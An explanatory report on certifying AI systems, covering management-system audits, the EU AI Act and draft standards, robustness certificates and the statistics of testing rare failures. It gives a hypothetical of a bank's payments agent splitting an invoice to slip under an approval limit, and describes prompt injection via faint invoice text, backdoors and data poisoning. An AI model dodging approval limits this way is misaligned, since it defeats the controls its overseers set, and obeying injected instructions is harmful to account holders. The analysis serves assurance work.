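# Certifying the technical properties of AI systems: resistance to manipulation, resilience and the absence of unintended misbehaviour

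## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a named object meets stated requirements. The object can be an organisation's way of working or a piece of technology, and in artificial intelligence the two lead to very different certificates. For example, a certifier might confirm that a bank reviews the risks of its AI systems every year, or that nobody can talk the bank's AI assistant into leaking customer data. An auditor can check the yearly review by reading the minutes and interviewing the people who attended. Checking the assistant requires finding out how it would respond to messages that nobody has written yet.

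Certifiers distinguish between certifying an organisation's management system and certifying its products. A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation runs its work. *Management System Standard Certification*, from the British Standards Institution (BSI), allows clients to put BSI's management-system mark on websites, vehicles and business cards, but not on products. A technical property is a fact about how an AI system behaves under stated conditions. Anyone who lets an AI system act for them has reason to ask about its technical properties: whether it resists manipulation, copes when conditions turn bad, and avoids causing unintended harm.

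### Networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it by feeding it examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so a reviewer cannot find a flaw by reading the program. James Bailey explains in the University of Melbourne's *Would you trust an AI Operative in the field?* that the weaknesses of an AI system do not show up as lines of bad code.

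An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. It generates a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act. The model receives a message and proposes an action, the software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

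The bank might have an agent that reads incoming email and makes payments. When an invoice arrives, the agent picks out the amount and the account number, compares them with the bank's records and sends the money. The agent includes its model, the bank's written instructions, the connections to the mailbox and the payment system, and whatever limits those connections enforce.

### Who checks, and how

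Conformity assessment is the general term for showing that something meets its requirements. Its vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

Testing means determining a characteristic of the object by following a procedure. An engineer who sends the bank's agent 1,000 prepared emails and counts the wrong payments is testing it. Inspection means examining the object and deciding whether it meets detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones. A payments specialist who reviews the agent's access rights and judges them adequate is inspecting it. An audit means gathering relevant information about the object and objectively evaluating how far it meets requirements set beforehand.

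*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit from a test by the judgement an audit requires. A test produces observations under particular conditions. An auditor may well use the engineer's results and the specialist's report, but has to decide whether the evidence is adequate for the claim and state the limits of that decision. If a test produces a thousand correct payments, the auditor has to judge whether a thousand is enough and whether the prepared emails resembled the bank's real ones.

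Certification comes after all of this, and it depends on who makes the statement. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object checks it, either itself or through a consultant under its control. In a second-party assessment, the checker has an interest as a user, as the bank does when it tries out a supplier's agent before buying. ISO/IEC also count regulators who protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Only a third party's statement counts as certification; a provider's own statement is a "declaration". A developer that publishes excellent results from its own safety tests has therefore not certified its system.

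Each type of body that does this work follows its own standard. Bodies that audit and certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Conformity Assessment*, a summary by an American accreditation body, such a certificate gives assurance that an organisation has implemented a system for managing the relevant aspects of its activities. Certificates for AI management systems, issued under ISO/IEC 42001, are of this type. Bodies that certify products, processes and services follow ISO/IEC 17065. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012) states that the aim is to give confidence that the product itself fulfils its requirements. Testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, published as ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Accreditation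 bodies check certifiers and laboratories against these standards, and ISO does not issue certificates itself.

A certificate that the bank's agent resists manipulation would be a product certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17065, its scope must identify the product, the certification scheme (the rules and procedures for that type of product) and the dated standard that the product meets. The standard is hard to supply for an AI agent, so even a competent, impartial and accredited certifier can lack an agreed requirement to assess the agent against. ISO/IEC 17065 covers how certifiers conduct themselves and leaves the content of schemes to their owners. ISO and IEC are writing guidance on schemes for AI systems, ISO/IEC 42007, but DIN's *Information technology* (2026) lists it as a draft from August 2026, with public comment open until 3 November.

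### The parts of a technical claim

Such a requirement could be written as a claim, which ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines as a true-or-false statement about limits on the value of an unambiguously defined property. The claim also limits the uncertainty about whether the value will stay within those limits for a stated duration and under stated conditions. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for much the same in a claim about robustness, which is the ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or conditions change in a defined way.

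Under these definitions, a certifiable claim has five parts: the object and its version, the behaviour, the conditions, the acceptance threshold and the confidence. The version largely determines how long the claim lasts, since a claim about one set of weights lapses when the developer replaces them. Threshold and confidence are easy to confuse. The threshold is the performance required of the agent, such as sending at least 99.9% of payments to the right account. The confidence is how sure we are, given the evidence, that the agent meets that threshold, such as 95%.

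People can fill in all five for an image classifier. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues evaluated a neural network that sorts magnified photographs of skin lesions into diagnostic categories. They added the kind of random noise that camera electronics produce and ran 1,000 simulations on every test image at each noise level. Mean accuracy was 0.713 ± 0.13 at a noise strength of 0.05 and 0.697 ± 0.21 at 0.1 (95% intervals).

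Their scheme requires the assessor to set a performance goal, but the worked example does not include one. Suppose a regulator chose 0.55. At the weaker noise level, the lower end of the interval is 0.583, so the classifier passes. At the stronger level it is 0.487, so the regulator could not claim with the same confidence that the classifier meets the goal, even though the average has barely changed. Whether 0.55 is good enough for spotting melanoma is a medical judgement, not a statistical one. Denzel and colleagues also leave unclear whether ± 0.13 reflects differences between images or between simulation runs, which a certificate would have to specify.

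The same five parts give a different picture for the sentence that a bank's directors would most like to read.

| Part of the claim | Skin-lesion classifier under noise | "The agent will not misbehave" |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | One trained network with fixed weights | The bank's agent, provided that its model, instructions and connections stay fixed |
| Behaviour | Returns the correct diagnostic category | Blank: no list of what counts as misbehaving |
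| Conditions | Test images with random noise of strength 0.05 | Blank: any email, from anyone, at any time |
| Acceptance threshold | Mean accuracy of at least 0.55 (illustrative) | Presumably zero failures, but of an undefined kind |
| Confidence | 95% | Blank: no defined set of cases to sample from |

The bank could fill some of the gaps by listing what the agent must not do. "Release 4.2 of the agent makes no payment above £10,000 without recorded approval from a named employee" is a good claim, and the payment software can enforce it by refusing the transfer. Each further item can become a separate claim. But the list covers only the misbehaviour its writers thought of, and the promise that the agent "will not misbehave" was supposed to cover the rest as well.

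ISO/IEC allow requirements to be general and allow an inspector to apply them by professional judgement. A certifier could therefore, in principle, rely on an expert's word to attest that the agent "behaves acceptably". The certificate would then be only as reliable as the expert's ability to foresee what the agent might do, and that ability may be limited because nobody can read the agent's network line by line.

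### Where the trouble comes from

The three technical properties differ in the source of the trouble: an adversary, the environment or a fault, or the system itself.

Resistance to manipulation means keeping to intended behaviour when someone deliberately crafts inputs or training data to change it. A criminal might email the bank an invoice that contains an instruction for the agent to use a different account number, written in text too faint for a human to notice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker might also tamper with the model during training so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears; Bailey notes that there is no easy way to detect such a "back door". The conditions of a claim about resistance to manipulation need to include a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker who can only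 send email is much weaker than one who has read the agent's instructions.

Resilience means continuing to work, failing safely or recovering when faults or unfamiliar conditions occur. Suppose the payment system stops responding just after the agent has sent an order. A resilient agent checks whether the payment went through before trying again, so that it doesn't pay twice. As an example of unfamiliar conditions, Bailey describes a self-driving car that could not navigate on a snowy road because it had been trained somewhere warm. The conditions in a claim about resilience therefore start from the operational domain, which is the set of conditions under which the system should work and for which its developers gathered evidence.

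Unintended misbehaviour is harmful or unwanted conduct that arises from the system itself, without an attacker or a component fault. Suppose the bank tells its agent to clear all outstanding invoices by evening. One is for £12,000, which is above the approval limit, and the manager who could approve it has gone home. Although nobody has interfered with the agent and every component works, it splits the invoice into two payments of £6,000, each below the limit.

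Owotogbe and colleagues divide robustness into an adversarial kind, which concerns deliberate attacks, and a non-adversarial kind, which concerns naturally occurring changes such as blur or a worn sensor. The first corresponds to resistance to manipulation and the second to much of resilience. Unintended misbehaviour falls outside this division because both kinds involve a change in inputs or conditions. A tester can apply a disturbance to check for resistance to manipulation or resilience, but misbehaviour may occur without one, in which case the tester has to wait for the agent to do something wrong under ordinary conditions.

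The borders are somewhat blurred. A supplier who has changed banks may write "disregard the account number in your records and use this one", the same words a fraudster would use. Whether a wrong payment then counts as successful manipulation or as the agent's own mistake depends on the sender's intention, which the agent cannot observe.

### "Certified" in the mathematical sense

Neural network researchers also use "certified" to describe a mathematical guarantee about a model's output within a defined set of inputs. This guarantee is usually called a robustness certificate, and it does not require a certification body. *Machine Learning Certification*, from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, presents the idea as a template with three parts to fill in, which are the property, the threshold and the range of inputs.

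Its toy example treats the equation y = x² as a model. An input of 1 gives an output of 1. A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to test or prove, and here it is that any input within 0.3 of 1 must give an output within 0.3 of 1. This is false, since an input of 1.2 gives 1.44. If the range is narrowed to inputs within 0.1 of 1, the outputs all lie between 0.81 and 1.21, so the specification holds for every one of infinitely many inputs. Algebra proves this without any testing. For real networks, specialised software does the proving. Testing, as RBC Borealis point out, searches for violations and offers no guarantee when it finds none.

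Either kind of certificate can exist without the other. A developer can compute a robustness certificate on its own, though in the vocabulary of conformity assessment, announcing it would be at most a declaration. A certification body can issue a certificate based entirely on tests, documents and interviews. It can also review a robustness certificate as part of its evidence.

### The average case and every case

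The toy example also shows the difference between average-case and every-case claims, which a buyer might confuse. Over the original range, from 0.7 to 1.3, the output of y = x² differs from 1 by 0.30 on average and by 0.69 at most. The average difference is therefore within 0.5, but the difference for every input is not, because inputs above about 1.22 exceed that limit. The mean accuracies of the skin-lesion classifier are average-case claims, while a robustness certificate of the kind just described applies to every input within its range.

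Which one the bank needs depends on the source of the trouble. Suppose the agent mishandles one in a million of the emails it ordinarily receives, and the bank gets 10,000 a day. The agent will then mishandle about one email every hundred days, which the bank may tolerate. But a criminal who discovers the wording that causes the failure can send it every morning, and the failure rate for those emails may be close to 100%. An average over ordinary cases is therefore a poor measure of resistance to manipulation, because the adversary chooses the cases.

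Averages are more useful for resilience, because power cuts and network faults are not usually aimed at the agent's weak spots. A measured failure rate therefore stays informative as long as conditions resemble those under which it was measured. For unintended misbehaviour, the bank would want a claim about every case, because one wrong transfer could cost more than years of correct ones have saved. Stating such a claim, let alone proving it, requires an exact description of the behaviour it rules out.

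## Why is a company's management system easier to audit than its AI?

An auditor of management systems starts with a written list of requirements. For AI management systems, that list is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Organisations that follow it must have an AI policy, assess the risks of their AI systems and the effects on people, audit themselves, and have top management review the results. An annex adds 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and testing. The organisation has to record which controls it applies and justify leaving out the others.

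### An audit from start to finish

Suppose the bank wants a certificate. It first sets the scope, the part of its work that the certificate will cover. If it chooses AI in retail lending and payments, the auditors will not examine the models on the trading floor.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read the bank's policy, risk assessments, list of controls and internal audit reports, and judge whether the bank is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they visit the bank to find out whether people do what the documents describe.

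The auditors cannot read everything, so they take samples. They might pick the payments agent and check the files for who approved its release, which risks the bank identified, what the tests found, and what happened when a clerk reported a wrong payment. Then they interview the clerk to see whether the clerk's account matches the files.

Suppose the bank changed its AI systems 400 times last year, and 20 of those changes lack the required approval. An auditor who picks 20 of the 400 records at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one unapproved change. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to tell the client that sampling leaves some uncertainty. But the list of records is finite, so an auditor who is worried by the sample can read the other 380 and know whether every approval is on file. An auditor can't check the agent's behaviour this way, because there is no such list of the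 emails it might receive.

A failure by the bank to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, for example if nobody has assessed how any of the AI systems affects customers. One unsigned form would be minor. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the bank has corrected any major nonconformities, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

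The certificate runs for three years. In each year before renewal, the certifier returns at least once for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the management system but always includes complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. Before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole system again and decides whether to renew it.

Since July 2025, certifiers of AI management systems have had a further standard to follow, ISO/IEC 42006. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1 that sets out the competence and rigour such audits need. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a summary from the Estonian standards body, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI presents unusual challenges and auditors need specialised knowledge. An auditor who has spent a career in factories would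 need to know enough about AI to notice that the bank had tested a model on its training data, though noticing that mistake is not the same as testing the model. ISO adds that schemes for certifying AI products can incorporate ISO/IEC 42006, but the standard does not supply the missing requirements for the product.

### What the certificate asserts

The certificate states that the bank runs a management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001 within the stated scope. It does not cover whether the agent sends payments to the right accounts. One control requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, but the standard sets no minimum level of performance. A bank could receive a certificate whether it requires 99.99% of payments to be correct or only 98%.

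ISO/IEC 42001 also allows managers to accept risks that remain after treatment. Suppose the bank's tests showed that faint text in an invoice can redirect a payment. The bank could record the weakness, have the responsible manager accept the risk, and keep its certificate. An auditor might well check whether the manager followed the bank's own criteria for accepting risks, but the bank largely decides whether those criteria are strict enough for an agent with access to customers' money.

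### Why records are easier to check than behaviour

A management system is easier to audit partly because its requirements can be checked as written. An auditor can read the bank's minutes to check that "Top management reviews the AI management system at planned intervals", and a second auditor who reads the same minutes will probably agree. Auditors can't check whether the agent resists manipulation until somebody has settled the threat model, the behaviour to test for and the threshold for passing.

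A bank also produces records as it manages the agent, such as minutes of reviews and signatures on release approvals, so this evidence exists before the auditor arrives. Evidence about the agent's behaviour exists only for the inputs on which someone has run the agent.

A management system is easier to audit partly because outsiders have little reason to search for its flaws. Many people would profit from finding an email that makes a bank's AI agent pay the wrong account, but no criminal makes money by finding a meeting that the bank forgot to minute. A company that wants a certificate does have an incentive to tidy up its files, and a dishonest one may backdate them, but auditors can guard against this by comparing records with each other and with what staff tell them.

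Policies and job descriptions also change slowly, so an annual visit is usually enough to keep track of them. A developer can replace the model inside the agent overnight, and the new model may respond differently to almost any input. The procedure for approving a new model stays the same, so the management system still works after the change. The bank's certificate could therefore remain valid even if the bank no longer had any of the AI systems it owned when the auditors first visited.

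Finally, auditing management systems is an established profession. ISO published its first quality management standard, ISO 9001, in 1987, and auditors have checked organisations against it and related standards ever since. The newer standards reuse much of the older text. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard for quality management in AI companies, has tables that match its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and its rules on documenting nonconformities are identical to those in ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor who can check a corrective action in a car factory can use most of the same method at an AI company. Software testing is also an established profession, but testers have no comparable set of agreed requirements for how an AI agent should behave.

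### What European law requires of the system itself

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does place requirements on the technology. The strictest apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The bank's credit-scoring model would be high-risk, but its payments agent probably would not.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level in three respects, which are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its performance must stay consistent over its whole lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the article separates robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of the problem. Robustness concerns errors, faults or inconsistencies that arise within the system or its environment,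 especially when it interacts with people or other systems. Cybersecurity concerns deliberate attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change the system's use, outputs or performance. The Act's "robustness" therefore corresponds roughly to resilience, while its "cybersecurity" includes resistance to manipulation.

Article 15 has no paragraph on unintended misbehaviour, but a lawyer could argue that the agent's splitting of the £12,000 invoice was an "error" within the system. Nolte and colleagues point out that the 2019 ethics guidelines behind the Act include minimising "unintentional and unexpected harm" under technical robustness, which gives this wider reading some support. The provider's duty under Article 9 to manage foreseeable risks might also cover the case, if someone had foreseen it.

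Article 15 sensibly contains no numerical thresholds, since an error rate that is tolerable in a system for sorting job applications could be disastrous in one that controls a medical device. The Act sets out the results that providers must achieve and leaves the detail to technical standards, as EU product law has done for many other goods. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers have to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act does not determine whether that accuracy is good enough.

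Nolte and colleagues find several further gaps. The Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, or explain what part accuracy should play in measuring robustness or cybersecurity. Its requirements apply to entire systems, whereas machine learning researchers mostly study models in isolation. The AI Act also clashes with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, which covers accidental as well as deliberate threats. Because the AI Act accepts certificates under the older law as evidence of cybersecurity, it is unclear whether its own cybersecurity requirements cover accidents.

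### The standards meant to fill the gap

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, the law presumes that a provider that follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, it shifts the burden to public authorities to prove that the provider does not comply.

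The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that share a technical committee on AI, for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. The two organisations could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management because, in the Commission's view, its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires. A bank with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gets no presumption of conformity from it.

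The new quality management standard, EN 18286, progressed fastest. Its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *EN 18286* listing. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when a Commission decision citing it took effect.

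The other standards are further behind. Most of the dates below come from Danish Standards' July 2026 overview, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The start dates for accuracy and robustness come from DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listings. The prefix "pr" marks a draft, and national standards bodies and others comment on the draft during a public enquiry.

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
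|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026; harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Enquiry finished by July 2026; committee working through comments |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry until 30 July 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
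| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; data quality | Enquiries expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

On these schedules, a provider in December 2026 can obtain a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not for its system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 deals with those properties indirectly. It requires the provider to write requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable. The provider must then plan its tests and choose the "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. One company might require that its credit-scoring model lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy when applicants misstate their income by 5%,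 while a competitor might allow ten points. Both could meet the clause if their limits suited the model's intended purpose and their records were in order.

An annex to the draft lists the parts of the Act for which the standard would give a presumption of conformity. It lists Article 17 (quality management), Article 72 (monitoring systems after sale) and one sentence of Article 11 (technical documentation), but not Article 15.

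### A cybersecurity standard without guarantees

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, deals more directly with the AI itself. Under it, the provider describes where and how its system will operate, identifies weaknesses and the threats that could exploit them, and decides which risks matter. The provider then selects measures, tests them and documents the work.

The draft groups the measures under five verbs from Article 15 (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control) and applies them to each of five kinds of problem: data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning (tampering with the model or its ready-made components), inputs crafted to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

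Suppose a fraudster adds fake loan histories to the data a bank uses to train its credit-scoring model. The bank could prevent some of this by restricting who can supply data, and detect some by looking for suspicious clusters of similar borrowers. If it found fake records, it could suspend the model, delete them and retrain. It could also cap how much the model can lend without a person's approval, which would limit the damage even if the other measures failed. An auditor can check that cap without understanding the model.

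The draft defines prompt injection and has a separate clause on threats to generative AI, which takes up about a page, compared with about eleven for the other kinds of problems. It covers model flaws only as weaknesses that someone exploits, so an agent that splits invoices on its own would again not be covered.

The testing clauses cover resistance to poisoning, crafted inputs, leaks of confidential information and exploitation of the model or algorithm. They also cover red-teaming, in which people act as attackers. The draft sets rules on when in the system's life to test and on stating how much the attacker knows, and it has a short subclause on acceptance criteria. According to its scope, the draft's objective criteria are for deciding whether a particular solution adequately achieves a particular goal related to a vulnerability, which is narrower than deciding whether the whole system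 is hard to manipulate.

CEN-CENELEC state in their introduction that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks", since nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. They also accept that some techniques may not be reasonably attainable for every type of system. In those cases, the provider may use alternatives and justify them in its documentation. A certificate under such a standard would mean that the provider had looked for the relevant threats, taken defensible measures and tested them. It would offer considerably more evidence about any one system than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but much of that evidence would still concern what the provider did.

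### Why the deadlines moved

The Act originally set dates for the high-risk duties on the assumption that standards would be ready. The Commission had asked for them by 30 April 2025, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, months after the first of those duties were originally due to apply.

Lawmakers responded with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals attribute a heavier compliance burden than expected to the late standards and to delays in setting up supervision and conformity assessment in the member states. According to the law firm Cooley, standalone high-risk systems, such as those for credit or recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, has until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August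 2027.

The difficulty of technical standards explains only part of the delay. Even EN 18286, the quality management standard, came out only days before the original August deadline and was cited in the Official Journal about ten weeks later. Without the postponement, providers would have had to comply without any harmonised standard.

### Does the order of publication reflect difficulty?

Europe had a harmonised standard for quality management by October 2026, while its projects on accuracy and robustness were two months old. This difference in timing is weaker evidence than it seems for the idea that organisations are easier to standardise than AI systems.

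Work on robustness began before August 2026. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 already refers to a planned "Part 2: Accuracy and robustness" in the 18229 series. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as transparency. Accuracy and robustness then became Parts 4 and 5, with new start dates. The committee may have split the work because the subjects proved hard, because it wanted to publish the easier parts first, or because it found five short documents more manageable than two long ones.

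CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They also allowed drafts to skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* notes that the quality management draft had overtaken a logging standard that already had expert consensus, because the ballot on the logging standard was still a few weeks away.

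Starting points also matter. The cybersecurity proposal, as published by BSI, drew on the March 2024 text of the Act. DIN dates the project from November 2024, and it reached public enquiry 18 months later. EN 18286 could borrow structure and wording from ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. That advantage has something to do with difficulty, since people have been writing management standards for decades, but it does not show that robustness is impossible to standardise.

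Some standards also break the pattern. Risk management is a process, yet comments on its draft closed on the same day as those on the cybersecurity draft. The draft on evaluating computer vision, a technical subject, was further ahead than either. ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a baseline security standard for AI models and systems, before EN 18286 appeared. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, the standard's principles cover the stages from design and deployment to maintenance and end of life, so it may resemble a process standard more than its title suggests.

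Politics may also have played a part, though outsiders would struggle to say how much. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The content of the two drafts is better evidence than their dates that a management system is easier to audit than an AI system. The quality management draft can require a provider to set a limit and keep to it, and an auditor can verify both. The cybersecurity draft has to allow for attacks that nobody has thought of and techniques that do not yet work for every system.

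### Does auditing the process help?

One reason to audit processes is that good ones prevent faults. A bank that reviews changes before release will catch some faults before they reach customers. For similar reasons, aviation authorities have long examined how engineers develop and check conventional aircraft software. Processes may also help with misbehaviour that nobody foresaw and that no test plan could therefore include. A company that monitors its agent and investigates complaints has a chance of noticing the split invoices and stopping the next ones. The draft of EN 18286 requires providers to review their quality management when an investigation of a serious incident finds it inadequate.

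Good processes also produce the evidence that a technical assessment needs. Under the draft, a provider must identify each version of its system and link it to the relevant documentation, write verifiable requirements, and describe test conditions well enough for others to reproduce the tests. Without these records, an outside laboratory checking the credit-scoring model would first have to find out which model the bank was using and what it was supposed to do.

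In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, welcomes EN 18286 for turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The law firm CMS says in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the draft translates Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. These are good reasons to have the standard, but finding out whether it makes AI systems safer would require comparing failures at certified and uncertified companies over several years, and even ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since the end of 2023.

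The main objection to process audits is that they are used in place of an assessment of the AI. A customer who sees a certificate with "AI" on it may assume that somebody tested the product, and a salesperson has little reason to correct them. Some certifiers offer schemes that assess the AI product itself, but a buyer would need to know how these differ from process audits to ask for one.

The Act's structure makes this substitution easier. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and leaves the detail to standards, but the robustness standard does not exist yet, and the quality management standard requires the provider to set its own limits. For now, the provider largely decides what "appropriate" means, and an auditor confirms that it followed an orderly process. For most standalone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, Article 43 does not require an outside body,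 so the provider assesses its own conformity. Authorities can still challenge the result, since Article 15 binds the provider with or without a standard, but they too would have to argue over what is "appropriate" without an agreed number.

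## How much can testing show about rare failures?

Suppose regulators did agree that the bank's payments agent may send money to the wrong account no more than once in a million tasks. A testing laboratory hired by the bank to check this would have to decide how many correct payments in a row are enough.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one task. Its chance of getting n independent tasks right is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that falls just short of the requirement could still pass every task by luck. The laboratory wants to set enough tasks that this would happen at most 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is almost exactly −p. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p tasks without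 a failure.

To support a claim of no more than one failure in a million tasks, a laboratory needs three million tests. It can run many copies of the agent at once. If each run costs 10p, the total is £300,000, which a large bank could afford. Checking the results is harder. A clerk who spent a minute on each payment would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years, so the laboratory would have to use a program. If the program detects only half of the wrong payments, the laboratory needs six million tests to support the same claim.

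A single failure changes the sums considerably. The laboratory can allow for failures if it decides beforehand how many it will accept:

| Wrong payments allowed | Tests needed to show a rate below one in a million | Rate that three million tests would support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1.0 in a million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 1.6 in a million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 2.1 in a million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 2.6 in a million |

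If a laboratory plans for three million tests and sees one failure, it can't then extend the run to 4.7 million. That would give the agent a second chance to pass, so an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer repairs the fault, the repaired agent is a new version and, strictly, the laboratory has to start again from zero.

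Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that makes a mistake once in two million tasks has half the error rate the bank allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing three million tests without a mistake.

### A billion hours

Three million tests are feasible, but aviation requires far more. In commercial aircraft, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put this at about one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, a laboratory would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate that rate, which is about 340,000 years of testing, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

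Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure, 115,000 years, because they assume a test of one billion hours. A test of that length with no failures would give only 63% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours.

The argument that testing alone cannot establish such reliability goes back to two 1993 papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system about which nothing is known except that it has run for n hours without failing. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it will run another t hours without failing is n / (n + t), which is 50% for another n hours. After a year without failures, the chance is about 92% for another month but only 9% for another decade.

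Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write the same program separately, so that the other versions can override one that fails. This works only if the versions rarely fail together, which engineers also cannot establish by experiment at these levels of reliability.

Aviation authorities nevertheless certify aircraft software, because they rely on more than testing. Engineers examine how the software works and how its developers built it, and use tests to support that understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is not currently feasible to understand neural networks in this way.

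### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

The best-known application of the rule of three is to driverless cars. In 2013, the American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

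That figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of demonstrating it, and an 80% chance would take 11 billion. Less serious outcomes need far less driving because they are much more common than deaths. For reported injuries, the equivalent minimum, with no injuries, is 3.9 million miles.

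Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which assumes no deaths. But in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car and later died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles can show with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 1.75 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the human average.

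A fair comparison has to count even a death that Waymo probably did not cause, because the human figure includes people who died through no fault of the driver they collided with. A death in August 2026, after the cut-off for Waymo's data, is even harder to classify. In Dallas, a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported. If both deaths count, the requirement becomes 578 million miles. Waymo says that it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatalities.

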